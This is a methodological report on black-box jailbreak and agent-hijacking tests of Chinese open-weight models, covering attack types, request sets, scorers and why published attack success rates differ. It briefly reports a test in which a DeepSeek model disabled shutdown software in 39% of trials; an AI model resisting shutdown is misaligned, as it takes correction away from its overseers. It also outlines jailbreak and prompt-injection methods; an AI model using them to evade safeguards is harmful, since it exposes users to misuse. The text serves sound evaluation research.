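# Black-box robustness tests of Chinese open-weight language models: what has been measured and how far the results can be compared

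## Chinese open-weight models and how they are tested from outside

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Chinese developers have released some of the strongest models of this kind. The four families most relevant to this report are DeepSeek, from the start-up of that name; Qwen, from Alibaba; Kimi, from Moonshot AI; and GLM, from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Since January 2025, companies, government institutes and academic groups have tried to get harmful answers out of these models or make them obey an attacker's instructions. Published attack success rates for models called "DeepSeek" range from about 10% to 100%. This spread could come from differences between the models or between the tests, and telling which requires knowing how each test works.

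### The model families

A model family's name covers many checkpoints, each a specific released set of weights. DeepSeek puts a date in the names of some of its checkpoints. NVIDIA, which offers V4 Pro 0813 on its platform, lists the weights as released on 13 August 2026. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson count Qwen among the most downloaded open-weight families, but they also report that Alibaba released its newest flagship without the weights. A result for "Qwen" may therefore concern a model that outsiders cannot download.

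Security companies, a non-profit and government bodies test these models from outside. The companies include SPLX and Enkrypt AI. Enkrypt AI published *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content, Security Research Finds* (2025) a month after R1 was released. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026) and Kimi K3.1 Pro for *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sometimes works with the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its test set-up in full.

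Chinese groups also test these models. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia says DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, took no funding from DeepSeek for its own evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Other results are brief database entries, such as an automated scan of a Kimi model recorded in AVID (2026), a public register of AI vulnerabilities.

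The dated releases below come from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. Not every evaluation in the right-hand column dealt with robustness.

| Checkpoint | Released | Evaluated by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Enkrypt AI |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | SPLX |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | September 2025 | AVID |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (0424) | April 2026 | FAR.AI, Concordia AI |
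| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | CAISI with the UK institute, Concordia AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August 2026 | Concordia AI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Concordia AI |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | Fangcun AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 (test published 9 November) | FAR.AI |

### Why test a downloadable model as a black box

A black-box test sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs without using its parameters or internal states. Outsiders can test a closed model only this way, but they can also inspect the internals of an open-weight model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, that a white-box attacker can use the model's parameters, architecture and gradients (which show how small changes to an input would shift the output). Li Xiaojian, who heads Fangcun AI, argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun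 urges greater attention to AI safety* that open weights give independent researchers more to examine than closed systems do. A black-box test of DeepSeek or GLM therefore leaves information unused, and testers should have a reason for choosing it.

One reason is that most people who use these models never work with the weights directly. Fangcun AI noted that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (units of text) in the week after its release on OpenRouter alone, a platform that gives developers access to models hosted by others. Someone who wants to misuse a hosted model can send a prompt, read the reply and try again. Xu and colleagues give their black-box attacker the same abilities, and most of the attack methods they survey require nothing more.

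The other reason for testing from outside is to compare open models with closed ones. Attacks that use gradients cannot be run against a closed model such as GPT-5.5, so they cannot show whether GLM is easier to break than GPT, but attacks that use only text input can be run against both. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, but it attacked the model only through its inputs, as it did the American models that it reached through their providers.

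Black-box tests make models easier to compare, but a low success rate is evidence about the inputs the testers tried. A search with access to the model's internals might find others that succeed.

### Three things called robustness

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The user is the attacker, and the harm comes from what the answer contains.

An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as reading e-mail, opening documents and running programs. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by planting instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent carries them out. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to the way agents combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data in a single input. The planted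 task need not look dangerous. One of CAISI's was to send an innocuous e-mail to an untrusted recipient, and a model might do this even if it refused every harmful question.

Resistance to hijacking is poor evidence of resistance to harmful requests, and vice versa. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was never hijacked by a publicly available attack, but it answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models did.

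Robustness also has a broader meaning that involves no attacker. In this sense, a model is robust if it gives the same answer when someone rewords an ordinary question or makes a typing error. Such a model could still be easy to jailbreak. Most published work on the Chinese families is about jailbreaks and hijacking, and "robustness" without further comment usually means resistance to one of those two.

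Some widely reported safety figures measure none of these. Fangcun AI found that in 39% of tests, V4.1 Flash-1017 disabled software meant to shut it down after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The rate was 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The testers were not attacking the model, so the 39% does not belong among attack success rates.

### A test in five steps

In a hypothetical case, a bookseller runs a chatbot whose developer trained it never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A tester wants to know how reliably the chatbot follows that training.

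1. The tester writes a request set, the list of requests that the model ought to refuse. Here it has fifty entries, one per novel, each asking who did it.
2. The tester chooses an attack, in this case some way of disguising the question, and an attempt budget of three tries per novel. A fixed attack stays the same for every model. An adaptive attack changes in response to the tested model's answers.
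3. The tester settles the model as configured: which checkpoint, on whose computers, with which settings, standing instructions and filters.
4. A scorer reads each reply and decides whether it gives the ending away. The scorer may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or a second language model.
5. The tester aggregates the verdicts into one figure, usually the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of successful trials}}{\text{number of trials}}$$

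Suppose a tester tries three times to get a chatbot to name the culprit in each of 50 novels, and 30 of the 150 replies do so. If each reply counts as a trial, the attack success rate (ASR) is 30/150, or 20%. But those 30 replies might cover only 24 novels, because the chatbot gave some endings away more than once. If each novel counts as a trial and one success in three tries is enough, the ASR is 24/50, or 48%. Both figures correctly describe the same replies, and a reader who sees only "ASR: 48%" cannot tell how it was calculated.

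The tester should also ask the fifty questions without any disguise. If the chatbot gives away 20 endings when asked directly, little of a 48% ASR by novel is due to the attack.

Published tests differ at every one of these steps, and the choice of requests alone can reverse a finding. CAISI gave 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. CAISI also gave the model ten tasks in developing working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without that framing, and it refused none.

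The choice of attack matters as much. CAISI's clearest demonstration comes from an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing hijacking attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while the strongest attack that US and UK government testers developed against that model succeeded in 81%. Configuration also matters. SPLX tested DeepSeek V3.1 with no system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of a conversation), with a short set of security instructions, and with a strengthened set. A company that deploys the model with careful instructions is running a different system from the bare release, even though both are called DeepSeek V3.1.

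Scoring sounds like the easy part. Xu and colleagues write it as a function with two possible values. If $P_{\text{harm}}$ is the original harmful request, $P_j$ the altered version that the attacker sends, and $M$ the model, the jailbreak succeeds when

$$\text{Judge}(M(P_j),\, P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true}.$$

The judge compares the reply with the original request, not the altered one, because the altered wording may make the attacker's aim hard to recognise. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't measure how useful the reply was, so CAISI also counted how many of the details relevant to each request appeared in GLM-5.2's replies. Jailbreaks often lowered this count, which means an attack can overcome a refusal but also make the answer worse.

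Aggregation holds the most traps for anyone who copies figures from one study into another:

- AVID gives Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 a score of 38.3 on a prompt-injection probe. The score is the share of trials that the model passed, 98 of 256, so the corresponding ASR is about 62%.
- Concordia AI reports that adaptive jailbreaks lowered safety performance by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. That is a fall from a starting level, and it does not convert into an ASR without further information.
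- In its Claude experiments CAISI repeated each of five hijacking tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.
- For GLM-5.2, CAISI used whichever of 31 public hijacking attacks worked best against each model, after choosing it on a separate set of scenarios. An average over all 31 would be a different quantity, and it could not be higher than the rate for the attack that really does work best.

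Even a carefully defined ASR leaves out much about an attack. Xu and colleagues point out that an attack with a high ASR may not reproduce from one run to the next, and that two attacks with similar ASRs may exploit quite different weaknesses, which would need different fixes.

### Model-level and system-level safeguards

Two kinds of safeguards can stop a harmful answer. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour that the developer trains into the model, so they are part of the weights. System-level safeguards are filters and classifiers that a provider runs on the model's inputs and outputs. A commercial service may use both, but someone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves gets only the trained refusals unless they add their own filters.

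Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with and without additional guardrails. The guardrails improved robustness to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the type of risk, with the largest gain in biology. This gap between two set-ups of the same checkpoint is as large as many of those reported between rival models.

In its safeguard and hijacking tests, CAISI left the American models' system-level safeguards on, because the public uses the models with them, and ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without any, because a self-hosted copy would have none. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they compare a protected service with an unprotected model. The results show how much resistance a person misusing each model would meet, but they do not show whether Chinese developers are worse at training models to refuse.

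Capability tests often run models with safeguards off to find out what they can do when nothing blocks them. According to TechInformed, the closed American models ran without their system-level safeguards in a comparison of hacking ability that included Kimi K3. Such results cannot show how well the public versions of those models resist misuse.

An open-weight model's trained refusals are not secure either. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that users can download GLM-5.2, remove its safety controls and run it without a commercial provider. CAISI therefore treats its prompt-based results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse a self-hosted model, because anyone who holds the weights can also modify them. The bound concerns misuse by whoever runs the model. A hijacker attacks an agent that someone else is running and cannot change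 its weights, but can practise on a downloaded copy.

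## Request sets, attacks and scorers, and how much they change the result

Most jailbreak testers take a published list of harmful requests, borrow attacks from earlier papers and use a program to score the replies, so the same few names appear in many studies. But two groups can both report "HarmBench results" after using different parts of HarmBench, different attacks and different scorers.

### The shared tools

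AdvBench dates from 2023 and contains about 500 short harmful requests. Many are near-duplicates, and later studies often cut the list to 50. Its original scorer counts an attack as a success if the reply contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a 50-request version on Qwen3-8B, one of Alibaba's smaller open-weight models.

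HarmBench followed in early 2024 with 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. It has its own scorer, a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B retrained to read a description of the behaviour and the reply, then return yes or no. Xu and colleagues used HarmBench when they attacked DeepSeek-V3 and three Qwen models.

JailbreakBench (2024) has 100 harmful requests, some from the two older sets, and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, which show whether a model refuses too much. Its scorer is a general-purpose language model instructed to give one overall verdict. StrongREJECT (2024) has 313 requests, but it matters here mainly for its rubric for grading how specific and convincing an answer is. Nguyen and colleagues applied that rubric to Qwen3-8B's replies.

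AgentDojo (2024) tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. The agent uses simulated tools to do 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling e-mail or making payments, and the planted instructions turn these into 629 attack cases. A program checks whether the agent carried out the planted task, so nobody has to interpret text. CAISI ran its hijacking experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo.

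The scanner garak, which NVIDIA maintains, automates the whole procedure. It sends a model batches of prompts called probes, each aimed at one weakness. It then checks the replies with matching detectors, which are phrase rules or small classifiers, and reports the share that passed. The AVID score for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 is this kind of pass rate.

Small request sets can't reliably show small differences between models. In a set of 50, each request changes the measured rate by two percentage points. If the 50 were a random sample and the model's true rate were 50%, the measured rate would fall between about 36% and 64% in 95% of tests. A ten-point gap between two models on a set this size can therefore easily be due to chance. With 400 requests, the range shrinks to about 45% to 55%.

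Another weakness of public request sets is that developers can train on them. Xu and colleagues worried that newer models might resist HarmBench only because it was in their training data. They ran two extra experiments and concluded that exposure alone could not explain the improvement.

### Kinds of attack

Xu and colleagues sort more than 30 published attacks by the mechanism each relies on. A simpler grouping is enough for most tests of Chinese models:

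- Role-play puts the request inside a story or gives the model a character to play.
- Encoding keeps the meaning of the request but changes its form, for instance into a cipher, program code or a language with little training data.
- Persuasion surrounds the request with reasons to comply.
- Automated rewriting uses a second language model to rephrase the request, often after reading the tested model's refusal.
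- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation that begins harmlessly.

Other attacks use gradients, or the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token, to search for an input that works. A black-box tester cannot run this search on the target model, but can send the target an unchanged prompt that the search found on another model.

Xu and colleagues' HarmBench results clearly show how much the kind of attack matters. The rates below are percentages of requests. Qwen2.5-Max is a closed model that outsiders can use only through Alibaba's service.

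| Attack | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-Max | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding: translation | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| Encoding: cipher | 40 | 13 | 50 |
| Encoding: program code | 56 | 69.5 | 80 |
| Persuasion | 63.5 | 61.5 | 66 |
| Automated rewriting | 54 | 47.5 | 80 |
| Multi-turn | 69.5 | 73 | 64.5 |
| Mutated ready-made prompts | 88.5 | 15.5 | 56 |
| Average of all 13 attacks | 61.6 | 35.1 | 61.8 |

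DeepSeek-V3's results range from 21% to 88.5% in this table, and an attack that also exploits token probabilities reached 99%. Changing only the attack, with the same model and request set, therefore produces most of the range from 10% to 100% that different studies have published for "DeepSeek".

DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B have almost identical averages but are vulnerable to different attacks. Automated rewriting worked far better on Qwen3-235B, and mutated prompts worked far better on DeepSeek-V3. If a study had used only one of these attacks, the choice of attack would have determined which model appeared clearly more robust.

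Results also depend on which model the attacker used to develop the prompts. Attacks that mutate ready-made prompts succeeded 52% of the time on average when the prompts were developed on the tested model. When Xu and colleagues developed them on one model and used them on another, the average fell to 8%. The two averages cover different sets of target models, so the exact gap means little, but it is large enough that a low score under transferred prompts is weak evidence of safety. Other attacks lost much less when transferred, and a few did better on the new model than on the original, probably because the new model was less well protected.

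Attacks also differ in how many tokens they use. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, the program-code attack used about 900 tokens per goal, automated rewriting 74,000 and the multi-turn attack 82,000. A table that lists these attacks side by side is therefore comparing results that took very different amounts of computation.

### When two rates can be compared

A measured attack success rate describes particular requests, replies and verdicts. A claim such as "Kimi is easier to jailbreak than GLM" is a broader one about how often attacks of a certain kind would succeed on harmful requests of a certain kind. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the measured rates can support such a claim only if the comparison makes sense at this broader level.

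Their analogy is a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of those on the standard treatment survive for three. If both figures were for three years, they would favour the drug. With different periods, they don't show that it is better, however many patients took part. Statistical tests account for chance variation, but they can't correct a comparison between two different quantities.

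To say what a success rate estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues specify three things: a criterion of success $s$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's knowledge, resources and number of tries. For a single try, the underlying quantity is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(M(P_j),\,P) = 1\,\right],$$

where $P$ is a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, and $P_j$ and $M$ are again the attacker's version of it and the model. The criterion $s$ is the ideal verdict, the one that a careful expert would reach with a clear definition in hand. A real scorer only approximates it.

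Comparing measured rates therefore requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and that each rate soundly measure its own underlying quantity (measurement validity).

Comparisons between attacks lack conceptual coherence more often than one would expect. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack on Llama 2 13B, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a rival attack based on gradients. The 31% came from one reply per request, whereas the 89% came from 392, eight under each of 49 settings, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival attack a comparable number of chances by trying 392 of the 500 suffixes it generates as it runs.

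Comparisons between risk areas can mislead in the same way. If a model complies with 60% of cyber requests and 30% of biology requests, it may be less robust to cyber requests, or the cyber requests may be milder. Tests are rarely calibrated for difficulty across categories. The comparison is meaningful if both sets represent what people actually ask, because it then describes how the model behaves in use.

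A high attack success rate is weak evidence that a model is unsafe if the test includes requests that the model may acceptably answer. Chu and colleagues compiled 160 supposedly forbidden requests, and between 31% and 52% of them counted as successes on the tested models without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found, for example, a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They also judged ten requests in the political category against the OpenAI policy they were meant to test. Answering would clearly break the policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would be plainly allowed in two.

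It can also fail at the scorer, and here using the same scorer for every model does not help as much as it seems to. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the scorer recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and a scorer judges about 80% of the replies from each correctly. On model A, it catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. On model B, it catches 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones. The measured success rate is then 46% for model A and 60% for model B, a 14-point gap caused entirely by the scorer.

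Changing the scorer can reverse which of two models looks safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues published attack success rates for two Claude models under two scorers. With a rule-based scorer, the rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer. With a language model as the scorer, they were 64% and 36%, so Sonnet looked safer.

An identical procedure does not guarantee a fair comparison, and it is not always needed for one. For example, a study of English and Chinese replies may need a different scorer for each language to apply the same definition of harm to both.

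A successful jailbreak in a mismatched study still proves that a weakness exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for such examples. Some comparisons also remain valid because the direction of the mismatch is known. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests against model A in one try and on 20% against model B within ten tries, with the same requests and scorer. Model A is then weaker, chance variation aside, because B's rate for one try cannot be above 20%. If A had been given ten tries and B one, these rates would not show which model was weaker.

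### What repeated tries do to a rate

How far extra tries can inflate a rate is a short calculation. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, and no try affects another. One try fails with probability $1-p$, so all $K$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, and

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for $K = 1$, about 60% for $K = 90$ ($1 - 0.99^{90}$), and 98% for the 392 tries in the Llama example, although the model is equally likely to refuse any single request in all three cases.

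Collecting more replies per request can reveal successes even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B. With one reply per request, none of their scorers found a success. With 100 replies per request, at an ordinary setting for randomness, half the requests had at least one success under their StrongREJECT-style scorer. If every reply had a 0.7% chance of success, about half the requests would succeed at least once in 100 replies, but a single reply to each of the 50 requests would usually produce no successes.

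Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies per request from the same model at a very high randomness setting, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of requests. The best of the 17 attacks that Chu and colleagues had tested on the model scored 88%. The two studies used different scorers, so the five-point difference is not meaningful. Still, an attack that takes dozens of tries should beat repeating the plain request dozens of times, and few studies report that baseline.

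The formula fails when the tries depend on each other. An adaptive attack revises each attempt based on the last refusal, so $p$ changes from one try to the next. A host that runs the model without any randomness returns the same reply every time, so repeating a request a hundred times adds nothing to the first try.

The formula also fails when its input is an average over requests of unequal difficulty. If one of 50 requests succeeds half the time and the other 49 never do, the average chance per try is 1%, and the formula gives a 60% success rate after 90 tries. The true rate is 2%, because only one request can ever succeed. For a given average, the success rate after repeated tries is highest when all requests are equally difficult, so the formula overstates it for a mixed set.

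Nguyen and colleagues tested a role-play attack built from nested stories on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply per request and on 66% with five. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each reply, five replies would have raised the rate to 85%.

That test was part of an experiment in which the ranking of two attacks reversed. In the original set-up, the nested-story attack had one reply per request, while an automated rewriting attack had up to 25, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each. Rewriting had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the story attack. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each attack at most five replies per request, by repeating the story attack five times and running a single five-round search for rewriting. The story attack's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%.

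Nguyen and colleagues showed that a ranking of attacks can depend on the budget, which many papers leave out of their headline tables. Their experiment does not establish that the story attack is better than rewriting. Cutting rewriting from five searches to one reduced both the starting points and the tries, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Rewriting also makes extra calls to a model to produce and check its prompts, so the two attacks took unequal effort even with five replies each. Nguyen and colleagues also ran each set-up only once.

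### Three scorers, three winners

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 requests for each, and scored the results in three ways.

Keyword matching counts a success when a reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier, which its makers trained on pairs of answers that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness, counts a success when its risk score is above 0.5. The third scorer is a larger Qwen model, Qwen3-30B, with StrongREJECT's written instructions. It notes whether the reply is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the reply is from 1 to 5, and combines the ratings:

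$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores zero. Under the published formula, an answer scores above 0.5 if its two ratings add up to at least 7, such as a 4 and a 3. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula in the thesis their paper is based on omits the rescaling, so some borderline verdicts may differ.

These are the success rates on Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | StrongREJECT-style |
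|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96 | 58 | 0 |
| Nested stories | 72 | 0 | 50 |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Persuasion | 68 | 2 | 36 |
| Rewriting by a separate attacker model | 90 | 34 | 20 |
| Rewriting by the tested model itself | 100 | 8 | 4 |
| Gradient-guided suffix | 74 | 24 | 28 |
| Genetic search over prompts | 86 | 16 | 46 |
| No attack | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The most successful attack depends on the scorer. Self-rewriting ranks first under keyword matching, translation under the classifier, and nested stories under the StrongREJECT-style rubric. Two papers using different scorers could accurately report that translation succeeds against Qwen3-8B on 96% of requests or on none.

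The same attack can score 96% or 0% depending on how the replies are scored. The attacker translates a request into four languages with little training data, sends all four versions and translates the replies back into English. Keyword matching counts the attack as a success if any of the four replies lacks a refusal phrase, but a reply can lack one for reasons other than compliance. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's output and found that in 31 of 50 cases the model had treated the foreign text as a translation exercise and turned the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped with it. Under StrongREJECT's instructions, a reply with no relevant content counts as a refusal and scores zero.

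Only Vicuna's replies were inspected this way. The same misunderstanding probably explains much of the gap on Qwen3-8B, because the scores follow a very similar pattern, but nobody has counted how often it occurs in that model's replies.

The case for treating the right-hand column as correct and the others as errors is good for translation but weaker for the rest of the table. Nobody has checked the Qwen3-30B scorer against human judgement on these replies. The same model also wrote the persuasion prompts and judged the intermediate steps of one rewriting attack, so it was partly scoring attacks it had helped produce. It is also closely related to Qwen3-8B, and earlier research has found that models can favour their own output.

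Neither scorer is consistently stricter than the other. The classifier scores translation much higher than the rubric does, but it scores nested stories at 0% on all three models, while the rubric scores them at 37% overall. Either the classifier misses harmful content inside fiction or the rubric scorer overrates it. Determining which would require human labels.

The study's only human check used the 100 replies per request that Nguyen and colleagues collected from Llama 2. Keyword matching counted all 50 requests as successes, the classifier counted 80% and the rubric 50%. One author read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. That favours the rubric, but it is one person's judgement of replies to plain English requests.

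A scorer's false positives add up when each request is tried many times. Suppose a scorer wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, independently each time. With 50 tries per request, the measured success rate will be about 39.5% even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A scorer that is accurate enough for single replies may therefore be useless for picking the best of many.

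### How well scorers agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published scorers with human labels. They include the scorers from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, and JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and grades the reply on each. Mu kept HarmBench's own classifier, but the other five scorers need a general-purpose language model as a judge. Mu used the same one for all five, a Qwen model modified so that it would not refuse to read the material.

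The labels came from two collections of English replies. JailbreakQR has 400 replies from two Llama-based models and two OpenAI models under five attacks. Three people judged each reply, and they agreed well (0.823, where 1 is full agreement). JailMeter-Eva has 330 replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. It excludes all refusals so that only the harder cases remain, and 73 of the 330 replies count as successes.

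In the table, accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label. F1 combines the share of the scorer's "successes" that are real with the share of real successes that it finds.

| Scorer | JailbreakQR accuracy | JailbreakQR F1 | JailMeter-Eva accuracy | JailMeter-Eva F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 92.5% | 95.2% | 89.3% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 89.5% | 89.8% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
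| JailbreakBench | – | 81.2% | 85.5% | 69.6% |

HarmBench's classifier was slightly less accurate than StrongREJECT on JailbreakQR, at 88.3%. On JailMeter-Eva, accuracy makes every scorer look better than it is, because a scorer that rejected every reply would be right 78% of the time.

Mu reports that 64.7% of the successes the JailbreakBench scorer declared on that collection were real. Together with the F1 score, this implies that the scorer declared about 85 successes, of which 55 were real and 30 were not, and that it missed another 18. It would report a success rate of 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels. The two rates are close because the missed successes partly offset the false ones, which might not happen with another model or attack.

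JADES made far fewer such mistakes, wrongly passing 5.8% of the failed replies in JailbreakQR and 3.9% in JailMeter-Eva. Even 3.9% is nearly four times the 1% error rate that badly distorted the result in the repeated-tries example. JADES also had some advantage on JailbreakQR, because the same researchers built both, and the scorer and the labels may reflect the same view of what counts as success. Its lead on JailMeter-Eva, which comes from a different group, is better evidence.

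Mu thinks the two best scorers rank highest because they break the judgement into parts, while JailbreakBench uses one overall verdict. Xu and colleagues found something similar with other scorers. A system of several cooperating model judges produced success rates within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure, while a single model prompted for a yes or no was off by 11.66 points. Llama Guard, a dedicated safety classifier, was off by about eight points but used an eighteenth of the tokens.

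Xu and colleagues found two recurring causes of error when language models judged replies. The judge took an eager opening as proof that an answer followed, or it misjudged harmful content set in a story. Huang and colleagues had to filter out replies containing only placeholder symbols, which their classifier had labelled harmful. HarmBench found that measured attack success fell as models produced longer replies. This is hard to explain if the scorer is right, because extra text at the end does not make a harmful answer harmless.

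Most of these errors are tied to particular kinds of attack. Translation produces replies that miss the point, stories confuse the judge, and garbled suffixes produce garbled text. A scorer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in a study that relies on one attack, and Mu gives no figures for individual attacks. All 730 labelled replies came from American models or models derived from them, so the error rates for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or GLM replies could be higher or lower.

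## Tests with fixed prompts by companies and non-profits

Attacks with fixed prompts are the simplest to run. Security companies, a non-profit and users of an open-source scanner have tested Chinese models this way. Their results include the 100% figures at the top of the published range, but one of those figures came from a test that allowed hundreds of prompts per request, and another came from a test that used a text anyone could copy.

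### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

On 31 January 2025, Cisco published one of the first company tests of DeepSeek R1, run with the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, applied an automated jailbreak to them and got a harmful answer from R1 to all 50. Cisco said the whole assessment cost less than $50.

The other five models were OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a rate of 26% for o1 and rates between 36% and 96% for the other four.

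Cisco's post hardly describes the attack, but members of the same team described it four days later in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). Their search program can adapt to a model when it can read the model's token probabilities, but it did not adapt to R1. The program developed its prompts on three smaller open models, and the researchers sent them to R1 unchanged. The attack on R1 was therefore fixed, though it allowed a very large number of attempts, with 240 prompts per request at the default settings.

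Cisco counted a harmful request as a success if any of the jailbreak prompts for it worked, so R1 could have refused most of the roughly 12,000 prompts and still had a 100% attack success rate. Press reports missed this. SecurityWeek wrote that all the jailbreak attempts had succeeded. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, but the 50 were the harmful requests, and the jailbreak prompts were machine-written.

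The paper's results show how much the ASR depends on the budget. In the table, the middle column gives the ASR when the researchers sent only the most promising prompt for each request. It is a range because they repeated the test with prompts from three different open models. The right-hand column gives the ASR when they sent every prompt from a search on all three models together.

| Target | One prompt per request (%) | All prompts (%) |
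|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2–4 | 36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12–18 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 28–42 | 86 |
| o1-preview | 10–14 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34–56 | 96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | not tested | 100 |

R1 has no single-prompt figure because the team lacked the time and resources to try anything else on it. Cisco's post also doesn't report how often R1 answered the plain requests, so it may have answered some of the 50 without any attack.

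The paper reports 56% for o1-preview, more than twice the 26% in the headlines. Other figures that reporters took from Cisco's chart match the paper: Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Claude, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives 96% for Llama. The team did not explain the change for o1. One possible cause is the choice of open models for the search, since Sabbaghi and colleagues got results from 6% to 56% on o1-preview by varying that choice. Another is o1's content filter, which did not block the same prompt every time. The researchers repeated a blocked query up to three times in the paper's experiments, but Cisco's post does not mention repeats.

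Sabbaghi and colleagues scored replies more carefully than most tests do, using HarmBench's classifier and then checking every apparent success by hand. They needed the manual check because, with 240 replies per request, a false-positive rate of 1% could produce an ASR of about 91% from scoring errors alone.

### What 50 successes out of 50 establish

A perfect score on 50 requests does not prove a true rate of 100%. The usual formula for sampling error is useless here, because it gives an error of zero whenever every trial succeeds. A better method is to ask how low the true rate $p$ could be before 50 successes in a row became implausible. The chance of such a run is $p^{50}$, and a 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end:

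$$p^{50} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.93.$$

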